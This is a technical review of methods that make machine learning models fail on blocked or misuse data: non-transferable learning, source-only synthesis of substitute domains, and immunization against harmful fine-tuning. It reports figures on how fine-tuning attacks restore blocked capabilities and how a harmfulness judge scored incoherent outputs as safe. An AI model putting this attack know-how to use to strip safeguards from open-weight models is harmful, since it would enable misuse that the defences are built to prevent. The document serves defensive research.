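# Blocking Misuse Data That a Model's Designers Have Never Seen

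## The problem: blocking data that nobody has collected yet

A machine learning model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs a task well. Fine-tuning is further training on a new and usually much smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on its own reports at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful tasks. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that work normally on most data but fail on one blocked kind, in some cases even after someone fine-tunes them on it. The designers must decide which kind to block before release, and they rarely have examples of the data a future misuser will use.

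The worry is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these controls don't work on a downloaded model, because users can switch off the filters, fine-tune in private, and share copies that nobody can recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open models trail the proprietary ones by only several months. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip out safeguards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still counts highly motivated malicious actors as a concern.

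Any protection that lasts has to be built into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them laborious. Some defences have not achieved even that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, that broke after fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the blocked subject. This makes it harder for designers to guess what data an attacker will use.

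### Failing as released, and failing after fine-tuning

In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and then tested it on USPS, a collection of digits that the US Postal Service scanned from envelopes. With ordinary training, the model read 86.4% of the USPS digits correctly, although it had never trained on any. The researchers then trained it to do well on MNIST and badly on USPS. Its accuracy on USPS fell to 14.5%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing, while its accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.9% to 97.9%.

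In this experiment, MNIST is the permitted domain (the "source domain" in the technical literature), the data on which the model must keep working. USPS is the blocked domain, or "target domain". The proxy dataset consists of the samples a defender trains on in place of the misuser's unknown data. It was easy to obtain here because the researchers used USPS images. Wang and colleagues call training with a known target "target-specified" non-transferable learning (NTL). They also tried a source-only version, in which the defender has only MNIST and a generative network synthesizes the data the model should fail on. Accuracy on USPS was then 13.8%, slightly lower than when the defender knew the target.

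All of these figures describe the model as released. NTL in this sense does not guarantee that the block survives further training. The stronger goal is called non-fine-tunable learning, which *Patronus* (2025) defines as preventing people from fine-tuning a pre-trained model to improper tasks. Blocking data at release is poor evidence that a model will still block it after fine-tuning. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) fine-tuned models that failed on one of two collections of small photographs, using a tenth of the blocked training data. One method, H-NTL, had reduced accuracy on the blocked photographs to 9.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 53.3%, most of the way to the 65.7% of an ordinary model, and the model still scored 84.7% on the permitted photographs.

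The original method of Wang and colleagues held up somewhat better in the same benchmark. The most effective of four fine-tuning routines raised the model's accuracy on blocked data from 9.9% to 37.8%, but lowered its accuracy on permitted data from 83.9% to 23.9%, so an attacker who wants one model for both purposes gains little. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the definition. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not count it, because its definition requires the model to end up above one threshold on the forbidden task and above another on normal tasks.

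### What the defender has in hand

Researchers who say a defence works on "unseen" data can mean very different things, depending on what the defender started with. The table lists six starting points, using the digit reader as the example for the first two and a language model that answers questions for the rest.

| The defender holds | Example | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted data only | MNIST images | Everything about the blocked domain, including which domain it will be |
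| Unlabelled blocked inputs | Envelope scans that nobody has transcribed | The correct labels, and the misuser's own scans |
| Harmful prompts without answers | Questions about how to commit a crime | The harmful answers on which a misuser would train |
| Harmful samples from the attacker's own distribution | Part of a collection of harmful questions and answers, while the attacker has another part | Only the individual samples |
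| Samples of other harmful categories | Questions and answers about crime, while the attacker brings animal abuse | A whole category of harm |
| Samples from an unrelated harmful dataset | Toxic text, while the attacker brings harmful questions and answers | The subject, the format and the way somebody collected the data |

The rows are not strictly ordered by difficulty. A defender with only permitted data knows the least, but source-only methods try to block everything else, so the defender doesn't have to guess what data the attacker will use. These methods risk blocking too much. A defender with harmful samples can block more narrowly, but may miss harmful data unlike those samples.

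Labels may matter less than one would expect, at least for a model that only has to fail as released. In *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, Zeng and Lu (2022) gave the defender blocked texts without their labels. Their training separates the model's internal representations of permitted and blocked text in two ways. It maximizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of samples based on pairwise similarities, and it trains a small extra classifier to tell which domain a text came from. These additions increased the MMD between the domains about tenfold compared with a model trained without them. The model then did badly on blocked text, while its error on permitted text rose by only about 1% on average. The defender still needs the right inputs, which are unavailable when the misuser's data does not exist yet.

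Much of the work on fine-tuning attacks assumes that the defender knows something about the data to be blocked. In their formal set-up, Li and colleagues assume that the defender's proxy set and the attacker's dataset are separate draws from the same forbidden distribution, so "unseen" data are new samples of a familiar kind. According to *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), a basic limitation of earlier defences is that they rely on prior knowledge of the tasks to block, and often on direct access to the fine-tuning data. The paper proposes making a model hard to fine-tune on anything, which removes the need for a proxy set but also makes fine-tuning hard for honest users.

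### A limit on what the proxy can tell

A defence can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, the model works on misuse data that the designers meant to block. In a false trigger, it performs worse on data they should have permitted. If nobody alters the model after release, a short calculation relates both errors to the distance between datasets.

Let $f$ be a fixed classifier, and let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over labelled examples, that is, over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Collect all the pairs that $f$ gets right into one set, $A_f = \{(x,y) : f(x)=y\}$. The accuracy of $f$ on $P$ is simply the probability that $P$ gives to this set, and likewise for $Q$. The total variation distance between two distributions, as *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

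$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Since $A_f$ is one of the events that the supremum ranges over,

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| = |P(A_f) - Q(A_f)| \le d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The accuracy of a fixed model on two labelled distributions differs by at most the total variation distance between them. The distributions include the labels, so two groups of people with identical images who disagree about the right answers count as far apart.

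Suppose the defender has driven accuracy on the proxy down to 10%. If the real misuse data lies at distance 0.6 from the proxy, accuracy on it could still be as high as 70%. The same inequality makes some false triggers unavoidable. Accuracy on permitted data at distance 0.2 from the proxy cannot exceed 30%, however the defender trained the model, so anyone with such data loses the use of the model.

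In a third case, the misuse data lies at distance 0.2 from the permitted data. A released model's accuracies on the two then differ by at most 20 points, whichever proxy the designers choose, so a model with 95% accuracy on permitted data has at least 75% on misuse data.

Two real datasets can be far apart even when both consist of handwritten digits that people read easily. After non-transferable training, the digit reader scored 97.9% on MNIST and 14.5% on USPS, so the two labelled distributions must be at least 0.83 apart, leaving sampling error aside. The ordinary model's scores on the same datasets, 98.9% and 86.4%, were only 12.5 points apart, so the bound allows a large gap in accuracy but does not produce one.

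This looseness is well known. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a bound of this type and lists two drawbacks. A finite number of samples is not enough to estimate the distance accurately, and the distance covers every possible event, including many on which no realistic model would concentrate its errors. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic for the second reason. (Both papers use a distance twice as large as the one here, which makes their bounds looser still.) Ben-David and colleagues replaced the distance with a divergence that counts only the errors a given class of models can make. Training a classifier to tell the two domains apart gives an approximation of this divergence.

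Zeng and Lu used that theory in reverse. Training that increases the divergence raises the theoretical upper bound on the model's error on blocked data. A higher bound allows more error but doesn't guarantee it, and they present this step as a hypothesis to test in their experiments. The inequality therefore helps show what a result on a proxy leaves uncertain, but it is a poor way to certify a model.

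### Why the bound stops at fine-tuning

The calculation applies to one model on two distributions, but fine-tuning produces a different model for each dataset. Suppose the defender fine-tunes the released model on the proxy data, and the resulting model $g$ still has only 10% accuracy on the proxy. An attacker later fine-tunes the same release on other data and gets a model $h$. The inequality holds for each model separately but does not relate $g$ to $h$. The failure of $g$ on the proxy therefore puts no limit on how well $h$ does on the attacker's data, because the weights of $h$ depend on data that the defender never had.

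A small distance between the datasets does not repair this. Li and colleagues point out that a model can be open to fine-tuning even if the attacker uses the defender's own proxy set. They look at a single small step of training. Write $\eta$ for the size of the step and $g_a$ for the gradient, the direction in which the attacker's data pushes the weights. Let $\Pi_S$ pick out the part of that push that lies along directions affecting the forbidden skill, and let $L$ be a limit on how steeply the skill can change. Then the attacker's gain from the step satisfies

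$$\text{gain} \le \eta L\,\lVert \Pi_S g_a \rVert + O(\eta^2).$$

The current level of the skill does not appear on the right-hand side. Two models can give identical outputs on release day but have very different gradients, so one may learn the forbidden task quickly and the other slowly. The result covers only one step and assumes that the weight directions that affect the forbidden skill are cleanly separated from those that do not. It therefore explains why low accuracy is not enough, but does not show what would be enough over a long attack.

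An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They used a benchmark of questions about invented authors and a language model that had never trained on the 20 authors they tested. For each author, the defender received four facts and the attacker eight others. The researchers applied existing unlearning methods to the defender's facts, fine-tuned the model on the attacker's, and measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of the target text the model can reproduce. Extraction strength rose from 0.032 at release to 0.257 after the attack under a method called RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 under another, NPO. Both ended lower than methods that had suppressed less, so the suppression had some benefit. Some of the rise is presumably memorization, because the scores also cover the facts the attacker trained on. Still, RMU's low score at release was a poor guide to its score after the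 attack.

### Four conditions for a defence

If no inequality carries over from the proxy to the attack, someone has to test the defense by running attacks. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what such a test should establish. They call a model immunized if it resists later harmful fine-tuning, and they assume the attacker has enough harmful data but too little computing power to train a language model from scratch. They give four conditions.

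**Resistance.** The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a highest acceptable value. Resistance is strong if the model never exceeds that value, however long the attacker trains it, and weak if exceeding it takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance looks like the realistic version, given what Casper and colleagues say about enough fine-tuning on enough data.

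**Stability.** The immunized model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did.

Generalization means that the defence works even though the defender does not have the attacker's samples. Rosati and colleagues distinguish in-domain generalization, where the defender and attacker draw different samples from the same kind of harmful data, from cross-domain generalization, where the attacker uses a kind of harmful data that is absent from the defender's proxy dataset.

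**Trainability.** Honest users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data in about the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is protected too. But Rosati and colleagues expect that without it, people who wanted to do harmless training would press to undo the defence. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* deliberately gives up trainability by proposing a model that resists all fine-tuning.

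A defence will fail to block some misuse data if it lacks resistance or generalization, and it will hurt legitimate users if it lacks stability or trainability. Readers cannot detect the harm to legitimate users from a report of high resistance alone.

Rosati and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much generalization across domains is realistic. They propose starting with BeaverTails, a collection of questions with unsafe answers, sorted by type of harm. The defender leaves out one category, such as animal abuse, immunizes the model on the others, and then attacks it with the one left out. The designers of SEAM, a later defence, ran a test of this kind. A harder version would immunize a model on toxic text and attack it with harmful questions and answers.

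Their own demonstration was much smaller. They took 380 random samples from BeaverTails and used 300 for training and 80 for testing, so every category could appear in both sets. The model was Llama-2-7b-chat, which is safety-trained, and GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. After immunization and 75 steps of attack, the average rating was 1.22, the same as for the original model before any attack. The model did learn harmful behaviour at higher learning rates, which any attacker can set. It could also no longer learn a harmless task. The sample answers suggest why the rating was good. As the attack went on, refusals were replaced by strings of disconnected words, which a judge of harmfulness will score as safe.

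## Generating neighbouring images with a generative network: the first source-only method

A defender who has only permitted data can still train a model to fail on other data by using a substitute for that data. Wang and colleagues, in work posted in 2021 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, generated the substitute. They trained a generative network to imitate the permitted images, pushed its output a set distance away from them, and then trained a classifier to get the resulting images wrong.

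The first source-only method was meant to protect intellectual property rather than prevent misuse. A company that sells a model for one kind of data may not want customers to run it on another kind. Preventing misuse poses much the same problem, because the defender knows what to allow but cannot list everything else.

Training lowers the classifier's performance on a set of data called the auxiliary domain. It may consist of real blocked data, such as the USPS scans, or synthesized images, and the training is the same for both.

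### Training a classifier to fail

The classifier consists of a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a few layers on top, which turn the representation into a label. Each round of training uses one batch of permitted images and one batch of auxiliary images. Let $L_S$ be the model's error on the permitted batch and $L_A$ its error on the auxiliary batch. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which for a single correct label equal the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label.

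$L_A$ has no upper bound, so a model trained to minimize $L_S - L_A$ could keep lowering the total by becoming ever more confidently wrong about the auxiliary images, while neglecting the permitted ones. Wang and colleagues therefore shrink $L_A$ with a scaling factor $\alpha$ and cap its contribution at $\beta$.

That still leaves a weakness. The model might make all its changes in the top layers while $\Phi$ goes on representing the two domains in much the same way. An attacker could then retrain the top layers with a few labelled images. So the full loss also rewards distance between the representations:

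$$L_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha\, L_A\, L_{dis}), \qquad L_{dis} = \min(\beta',\; \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{MMD}).$$

Both scaling factors are 0.1 and both caps are 1.0. Because $L_A$ and $L_{dis}$ are multiplied together, training gives little reward unless the answers are wrong and the representations are separate.

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Zeng and Lu later used on text. Write $z_s$ and $z_s'$ for the representations of two permitted images, and $z_a$ and $z_a'$ for those of two auxiliary images. Then

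$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lVert z_s - z_s'\rVert^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lVert z_s - z_a\rVert^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lVert z_a - z_a'\rVert^2}\big].$$

Each exponential is a similarity score, equal to 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two domains.

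Suppose every representation is a single number, with all the permitted images at 0 and all the auxiliary images at 1. Points within a domain coincide, so the outer terms are both 1. Subtracting the middle term, $2e^{-1}$ or about 0.74, gives an MMD of about 1.26. The MMD would be about 0.44 with the auxiliary images at 0.5, and about 1.96 with them at 2. It can never exceed 2, so moving the domains further apart soon has almost no effect on it. In practice, Wang and colleagues combined five similarity functions of different widths. Changing their number or spacing hardly affected the results.

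With the MMD of 1.26, if the model gives the correct label of each auxiliary image a probability of one in 10,000, then $L_A$ is about 9.2, $L_{dis}$ is 0.126, and the reward for failing is $0.1 \times 9.2 \times 0.126$, or about 0.12, well below the cap of 1.0. The caps seem to be mainly a precaution, and Wang and colleagues say that the MMD never reached its own cap in their experiments.

Wang and colleagues use the distance term to make a model's representations carry as much information as possible about which domain an image came from. People who want a model to work across all domains try to remove that information. Wang and colleagues prove that raising the MMD to its limit increases the information about the domain, assuming that the two domains have equally many samples, spread symmetrically around their centres. They also estimated the information directly, by training small classifiers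 to guess the domain from the representation, and found that it rose during training on MNIST.

### Synthesizing the auxiliary images

The images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator takes random noise and a digit label and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and predicts whether it is real and which digit it shows.

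In the first stage, the GAN learns the permitted domain. The discriminator learns to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, and to classify the digits in the real images. The generator learns to produce images for which the discriminator outputs 1. An additional step trains both networks together so that the discriminator classifies an image generated from the label 7 as a 7. By the end, the generator can produce imitation MNIST digits whose labels are known.

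In the next stage the researchers freeze the discriminator and train only the generator, with a different loss:

$$L_{aug} = -\min\{dis,\; \mathrm{MMD}\} + L_{label}.$$

This MMD compares real permitted images with generated ones, using the discriminator's internal features. Minimizing the loss pushes the generated images away from the real ones until the distance reaches the limit $dis$, beyond which more distance no longer lowers the loss. The label loss $L_{label}$ rises when the discriminator fails to recognize the intended digit. Without it, the generator could reach any distance by producing noise, and a classifier that fails on noise may still recognize digits in other people's handwriting accurately.

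The label loss also limits the styles the generator can produce. It uses the discriminator, a small network trained to recognise digits on permitted images and the generator's imitations of them, to check whether an image still shows a 7. The protected classifier starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it may recognise digits in styles that the discriminator cannot. Training does not reward the generator for producing those styles.

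Wang and colleagues used five distance limits, from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Changing only the distance gives little variety, because training always follows the steepest route and all five sets might lie along the same line. To vary the direction too, they make a copy of the trained GAN for each direction and freeze part of its generator before pushing it away. They divide each layer's units into four equal parts and freeze one part for the first direction, two for the next, and so on, so each copy has a different set of free weights.

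Taken literally, this description means that the whole generator is frozen for the last of the four directions, so its output would not change. Wang and colleagues also give pseudocode, but they don't specify the counter's starting value. If it starts at zero, the four copies have none, a quarter, a half and three quarters of their units frozen, which makes more sense.

Five distances and four directions give twenty sets of synthesized images, which together form the auxiliary domain. This domain has 8,000 images, the same number as the permitted domain, so each set would supply about 400 if they contributed equally.

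Freezing is an indirect way to get variety. The procedure doesn't measure how much the four directions differ, or whether any of them leads towards a collection that somebody might use. *Model Barrier* (2023), which proposes a rival method, similarly objects that the generator's directions are fixed in advance and leave out others.

### Five collections of digits

The main experiment used five collections of digits: MNIST; USPS; SVHN, house numbers from Google Street View; MNIST-M, MNIST digits on varied backgrounds; and SYN-D, synthetic digits on noisy and complex backgrounds. Wang and colleagues took each collection in turn as the permitted domain, synthesized its neighbours, trained a classifier, and tested it on 1,000 images from each of the other four. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

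They had already trained target-specified models for every pair of collections, so we can see how much difference the missing target data made. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four collections that were not permitted. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Permitted domain | Ordinary training | Target-specified | Source-only | Highest source-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 20.8%, on SVHN |
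| USPS | 45.1% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 10.1%, on MNIST-M |
| SVHN | 52.7% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 12.7%, on SYN-D |
| MNIST-M | 67.6% | 13.7% | 12.6% | 20.1%, on SYN-D |
| SYN-D | 52.0% | 9.6% | 20.2% | 39.2%, on MNIST |

For USPS, SVHN and MNIST-M, the defender lost nothing on average by not knowing the target. Source-only training removed 82.6%, 78.6% and 81.4% of the ordinary model's accuracy on the other collections, compared with 80.2%, 78.4% and 79.8% for target-specified training. These differences are too small to matter, because a model that gave the same digit for every image would score that digit's share of the test set, so it means little whether a score is 7% or 12%.

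With MNIST as the permitted domain, the average drop was 72.3% without the target data and 78.2% with it. Most of the gap came from SVHN, where the source-only model still scored 20.8%. The ordinary model scored only 33.3% there, so the training cut an already low score by little more than a third.

SYN-D was the clear failure, with an average drop of 61.1% instead of 81.6%. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at 39.2%, compared with 10.7% when the defender had MNIST images to train on and 60.4% for an ordinary model trained on SYN-D. Across all twenty pairs, source-only models averaged 13.3% accuracy and target-specified models 11.0%, and the pair of SYN-D and MNIST accounts for more than half of the difference. A defender who looked only at the average would probably be satisfied, even though a misuser with plain handwritten digits could still classify about two in five of them correctly.

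Cluttered backgrounds alone do not explain the leak. A generator trained on cluttered images may never produce white digits on plain black, but the model trained on MNIST-M, which is also cluttered, still fell to 14.7% on MNIST. The leak appeared in all three training runs, and the score varied by only about one point between them.

Source-only training lowered accuracy on the permitted collection by only 0 to 2.2 points, about the same as target-specified training. The test images came from that same collection, however, so accuracy was not measured for people whose permitted images look slightly different.

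### Other researchers' reruns

Two later papers reran the source-only method to compare it with their own. *Model Barrier* used the original code on four of the five digit collections, leaving out SYN-D, and found an average drop of 75.1%. The five drops that Wang and colleagues report average 75.2%. Individual results agree less closely. With SVHN permitted, the drop was 64.1% in the rerun and 78.6% in the original.

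*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reran the method on three digit pairs. The leak from SYN-D to MNIST largely disappeared, with accuracy falling to 14.4%. But accuracy fell only to 22.9% from MNIST-M to MNIST, where Wang and colleagues had reached 14.7%, and to 18.6% from SVHN to SYN-D, where they had reached 12.7%. Which data the method fails to block seems to depend on details of the set-up. This is a problem for a defender who has no target data, because finding the failures requires that data.

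### Photographs and rendered objects

Wang and colleagues also used photographs, because digits are an easy case. CIFAR10 and STL10 are collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and removing one class from each leaves nine that they share. With CIFAR10 permitted, the model trained by the source-only method scored 87.8% on CIFAR10 and 10.2% on STL10. With STL10 permitted, it scored 84.9% on STL10 and 10.2% on CIFAR10. Random guessing among nine classes would score about 11%, so on these figures the block was complete.

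VisDA contains synthetic training images and real validation images of objects in the same 12 categories. In one set of runs, an ordinary model trained on the synthetic images scored 45.2% on the real ones. Source-only training reduced this to 11.3%, and target-specified training reduced it to 8.9%. Accuracy on the synthetic images was 92.4% after source-only training, one point below the ordinary model's.

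Hong and colleagues got much less favourable results in their 2024 reruns. The figures below are the target accuracy for each pair, with the image size in pixels.

| Permitted to blocked | Image size | Ordinary training | Target-specified | Source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 32 × 32 | 61.6% | 49.6% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 64 × 64 | 67.6% | 9.9% | 47.2% |
| VisDA, synthetic to real | 32 × 32 | 22.4% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
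| VisDA, synthetic to real | 64 × 64 | 35.6% | 8.5% | 18.4% |

On the smaller photographs, source-only training did not block STL10, and accuracy ended slightly above that of an ordinary model. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution, and target-specified training also did badly at that size. But resolution cannot be the only cause, because at 64 × 64 the defender with STL10 images brought accuracy down to chance, while the defender without them left it at 47.2%, 37 points higher.

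Accuracy on the blocked data was higher after source-only training than after target-specified training in all nine comparisons in the 2024 paper, including those on digits and on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects. Source-only training reduced accuracy on the permitted data less in five of the nine: the three digit pairs, and CIFAR10 and VisDA at the smaller image size. For example, when SYN-D was the permitted data, accuracy on it was 96.3% after source-only training and 89.5% after target-specified training.

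Both sets of results come from people with a method to promote, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. Results in the original paper suggest how much tuning might matter. Wang and colleagues varied the scaling factor $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.50 and concluded that the method works across the range. This is clearly true for target-specified training on VisDA, where accuracy on the real images stayed between 8.7% and 11.3%. For source-only training, however, it ranged from 14.4% to 28.4%. Varying $\alpha'$ over the same range moved it between 14.6% and 32.5%, with the lowest figure at 0.1, the value the researchers used everywhere else. Accuracy on the synthetic images hardly changed, so a defender with only those images could not tell a good setting from a poor one.

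The method performs poorly on more difficult images even when the defender has the target data. In their 2025 benchmark, Hong and colleagues applied the target-specified version to pairs of domains from Office-Home, and accuracy on the blocked domain fell only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, another collection with several domains, it fell from 9.9% to 1.4%, but accuracy on the permitted domain also fell, from 45.6% to 7.6%. Some of the weakness therefore comes from the training, and better synthesized images would not remove it.

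### Permitting only stamped images

In one experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues reversed the approach by blocking everything except images that carry an authorization patch.

The patch is a pattern that covers the whole image. The owner adds a fixed amount to the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which is three quarters of all pixels. On a scale of 0 to 255, the amount is 20 for MNIST, USPS and SVHN, 80 for the more complicated digits and the small photographs, and 100 for VisDA.

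The permitted domain then consists of the source images with the patch. The auxiliary domain has three ingredients in equal parts:

- the same source images without the patch
- synthesized neighbours without the patch
- synthesized neighbours with the patch

The patched neighbours are there to stop the model from learning to work on any image with a patch. It should work only on images that have the patch and come from the right collection.

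On digits, the five models scored between 88.9% and 98.9% on the patched images they were meant to accept, and averaged between 9.1% and 19.2% on everything else. The highest accuracy on images a model was meant to reject came from the model for patched MNIST-M, which correctly classified 42.7% of MNIST digits with the patch and 9.5% without it. The two collections contain the same handwriting on different backgrounds. Similarly, on photographs, the model for patched CIFAR10 images scored 42.3% on patched STL10 images and 13.5% on unpatched ones.

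In both cases the patch accounted for most of the blocking, and the model did not learn from the synthesized neighbours that the patch was not enough. Wang and colleagues say that 42.7% accuracy would discourage people from using the model. It probably would discourage someone who wanted a reliable digit reader, but it is more than four times the accuracy of guessing.

The patch protects less against a determined misuser, since anyone who discovers the pattern can add it to their own images. Wang and colleagues say they did not try to make the patch hard to forge. Honest users also have to add it to every image before the model will work on it. The model for patched MNIST scored only 11.6% on ordinary, unpatched MNIST.

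Synthesized data plays a smaller role here than in the main experiment because the owner can produce unlimited unpatched source images, which are genuine examples of what the model should reject. But choosing what to permit is easy only when someone controls how images reach the model. A hospital could have its scanners add the patch, whereas the publisher of a downloadable model cannot expect every user to add it.

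### What the unknown domains had in common

The digit results are good evidence that training a model on synthesized neighbouring images can also degrade its performance on real datasets the defender never used. Training with synthesized images close to MNIST reduced accuracy on USPS, MNIST-M and SYN-D to between 11% and 14%. It is less clear how far from the permitted data this effect extends.

The synthesized images lie close to the permitted ones. In the one-number example above, an MMD of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 between the two groups of points, and the largest limit, 0.5, to a gap of about 0.54. The maximum MMD in that example is 2. Wang and colleagues describe the synthesized images as a neighbourhood of the permitted domain, and the hope is that a model trained to fail throughout the neighbourhood will also fail beyond it. The loss does not guarantee this. A model can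 learn to recognize the generator's style and fail on that, while still working on images that look unlike both the permitted and the synthesized ones. The CIFAR10 reruns at 64 × 64 are consistent with this, because accuracy on CIFAR10 stayed high and the same training succeeded when it had real STL10 images.

Every "unknown" domain in these experiments also had the same classes as the permitted one. The test collections differed in background, colour, handwriting and camera, but they always contained the digits 0 to 9, or the same nine kinds of animal and vehicle. In 2024, Hong and colleagues described the source-only task as lowering performance on data with the same contents in different styles, and in their 2025 survey they state that they assume a shared set of labels. The generator's label loss depends on this assumption, since every synthesized image must be recognizable as a member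 of a permitted class.

Someone misusing a general-purpose model may want it to predict something outside its original labels. A digit reader, for example, has no output for a face, so this person would have to replace its top layer and fine-tune it. Wang and colleagues did not test their source-only models against fine-tuning on blocked data.

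## Restyling, augmenting and perturbing the permitted data: later source-only methods

Like the first source-only method, later ones make substitute images, treat them as the blocked domain, and train the model to fail on them. But they make the substitutes differently, and so rest on different assumptions about unseen data. CUTI-domain (2023), its extension CUPI-domain (2024) and H-NTL (2024) assume that unseen data shows the same things in a different style. DSO (2023) assumes that it lies within a set distance of the permitted data. MAP (2024) aims to cover many styles at once, and can do so even without the permitted data.

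### Giving images random styles

The networks in these experiments turn an image into a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel records where some pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears. Style transfer redraws one picture in the manner of another. Researchers who work on it conjecture that the average and spread of a channel's values mostly reflect style (texture, brightness and background), and that what remains after removing them mostly reflects shape.

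Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) uses this idea to restyle an image. If a channel $f$ has average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the new style has average $\mu'$ and spread $\sigma'$, then

$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'.$$

A channel with the values 3 and 5 has an average of 4 and a spread of 1. Changing the average to 10 and the spread to 2 turns the values into 8 and 12. The second value is still the larger one, so the pattern stays in the same place, but both values are higher.

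*Model Barrier* introduced CUTI-domain, which adds random noise to AdaIN to produce images in random styles. The method mixes these with images from the 2022 generator and uses the mixture as a substitute for data from the blocked domain.

The method also builds a third domain between the permitted data and the substitutes. While a substitute image passes through the network, a small extra module rescales and shifts its channels using the averages and spreads of permitted images. The resulting features keep the substitute's content but have a style closer to that of the permitted images. The model learns to fail on both the substitutes and these in-between features, alternating between them on successive passes through the data. The in-between domain should act as a barrier close to the permitted data.

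*Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended this into CUPI-domain, which removes a substitute's own style before adding the permitted one, keeps a running record of each class's style, and adds loss terms that push the two domains' styles apart.

The same four researchers developed both methods, and they reran the 2022 method for comparison. The table gives average accuracy on blocked data, calculated from the drops they report. All results are for source-only training.

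| Images | Ordinary training | 2022 method | CUTI-domain | CUPI-domain | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digit collections | 64.0% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Office-Home, 65 categories | 61.4% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 32.0% | 1.5% |
| DomainNet, 345 categories | 21.8% | 17.4% | 14.6% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

There was little left to gain on digits. The drop in accuracy from 12.8% to 8.9% moves the model from slightly above guessing to slightly below it, a difference a misuser would hardly notice. The researchers call the drop statistically significant, but their tables do not give the spread between runs. On VisDA, *Model Barrier* reports that CUTI-domain did only slightly better than the 2022 method.

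The results differ on Office-Home, which shows the same 65 kinds of object as art, clipart, product pictures and real-world photographs. The 2022 method lowered accuracy on the blocked styles by only 5.4 points, while CUPI-domain lowered it by 29.5. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Both methods lowered accuracy on the permitted style by around five points.

The results behind this average vary a lot, though. CUPI-domain cut average accuracy on the other three styles to 12.9% when clipart was the permitted style, but only to 49.4% when real-world photographs were. In the latter case, accuracy on product pictures fell only from 75.5% to 70.8%. On DomainNet, the model permitted to work on clipart scored 31.6% on sketches both before and after the training. The model permitted to work on real photographs lost 11.7 points of accuracy on those photographs.

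CUPI-domain changes both the substitute images and the training, so the source-only results alone do not show which change helped. With real blocked images, the 2022 method lowered accuracy on the blocked Office-Home styles by 41.7 points and CUPI-domain lowered it by 50.5, so the better training added about nine points. The source-only gap between the two methods was 24 points, and the restyled images probably account for much of the rest.

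### Blurring and sharpening

H-NTL, the method in the 2024 paper by Hong and colleagues, starts from a causal model in which content (a camel) and style (a desert background, a camera's colours) together produce an image. The label depends only on content and the domain only on style. Content and style can still be correlated, because camels tend to appear in deserts.

Training has two stages. First, two encoders learn to describe each image, one by its content $c$ and the other by its style $s$. They learn by maximizing

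$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid c)] + \mathbb{E}[\log p(d\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid c,s)]\\ &\quad - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(c)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(s)\big).\end{aligned}$$

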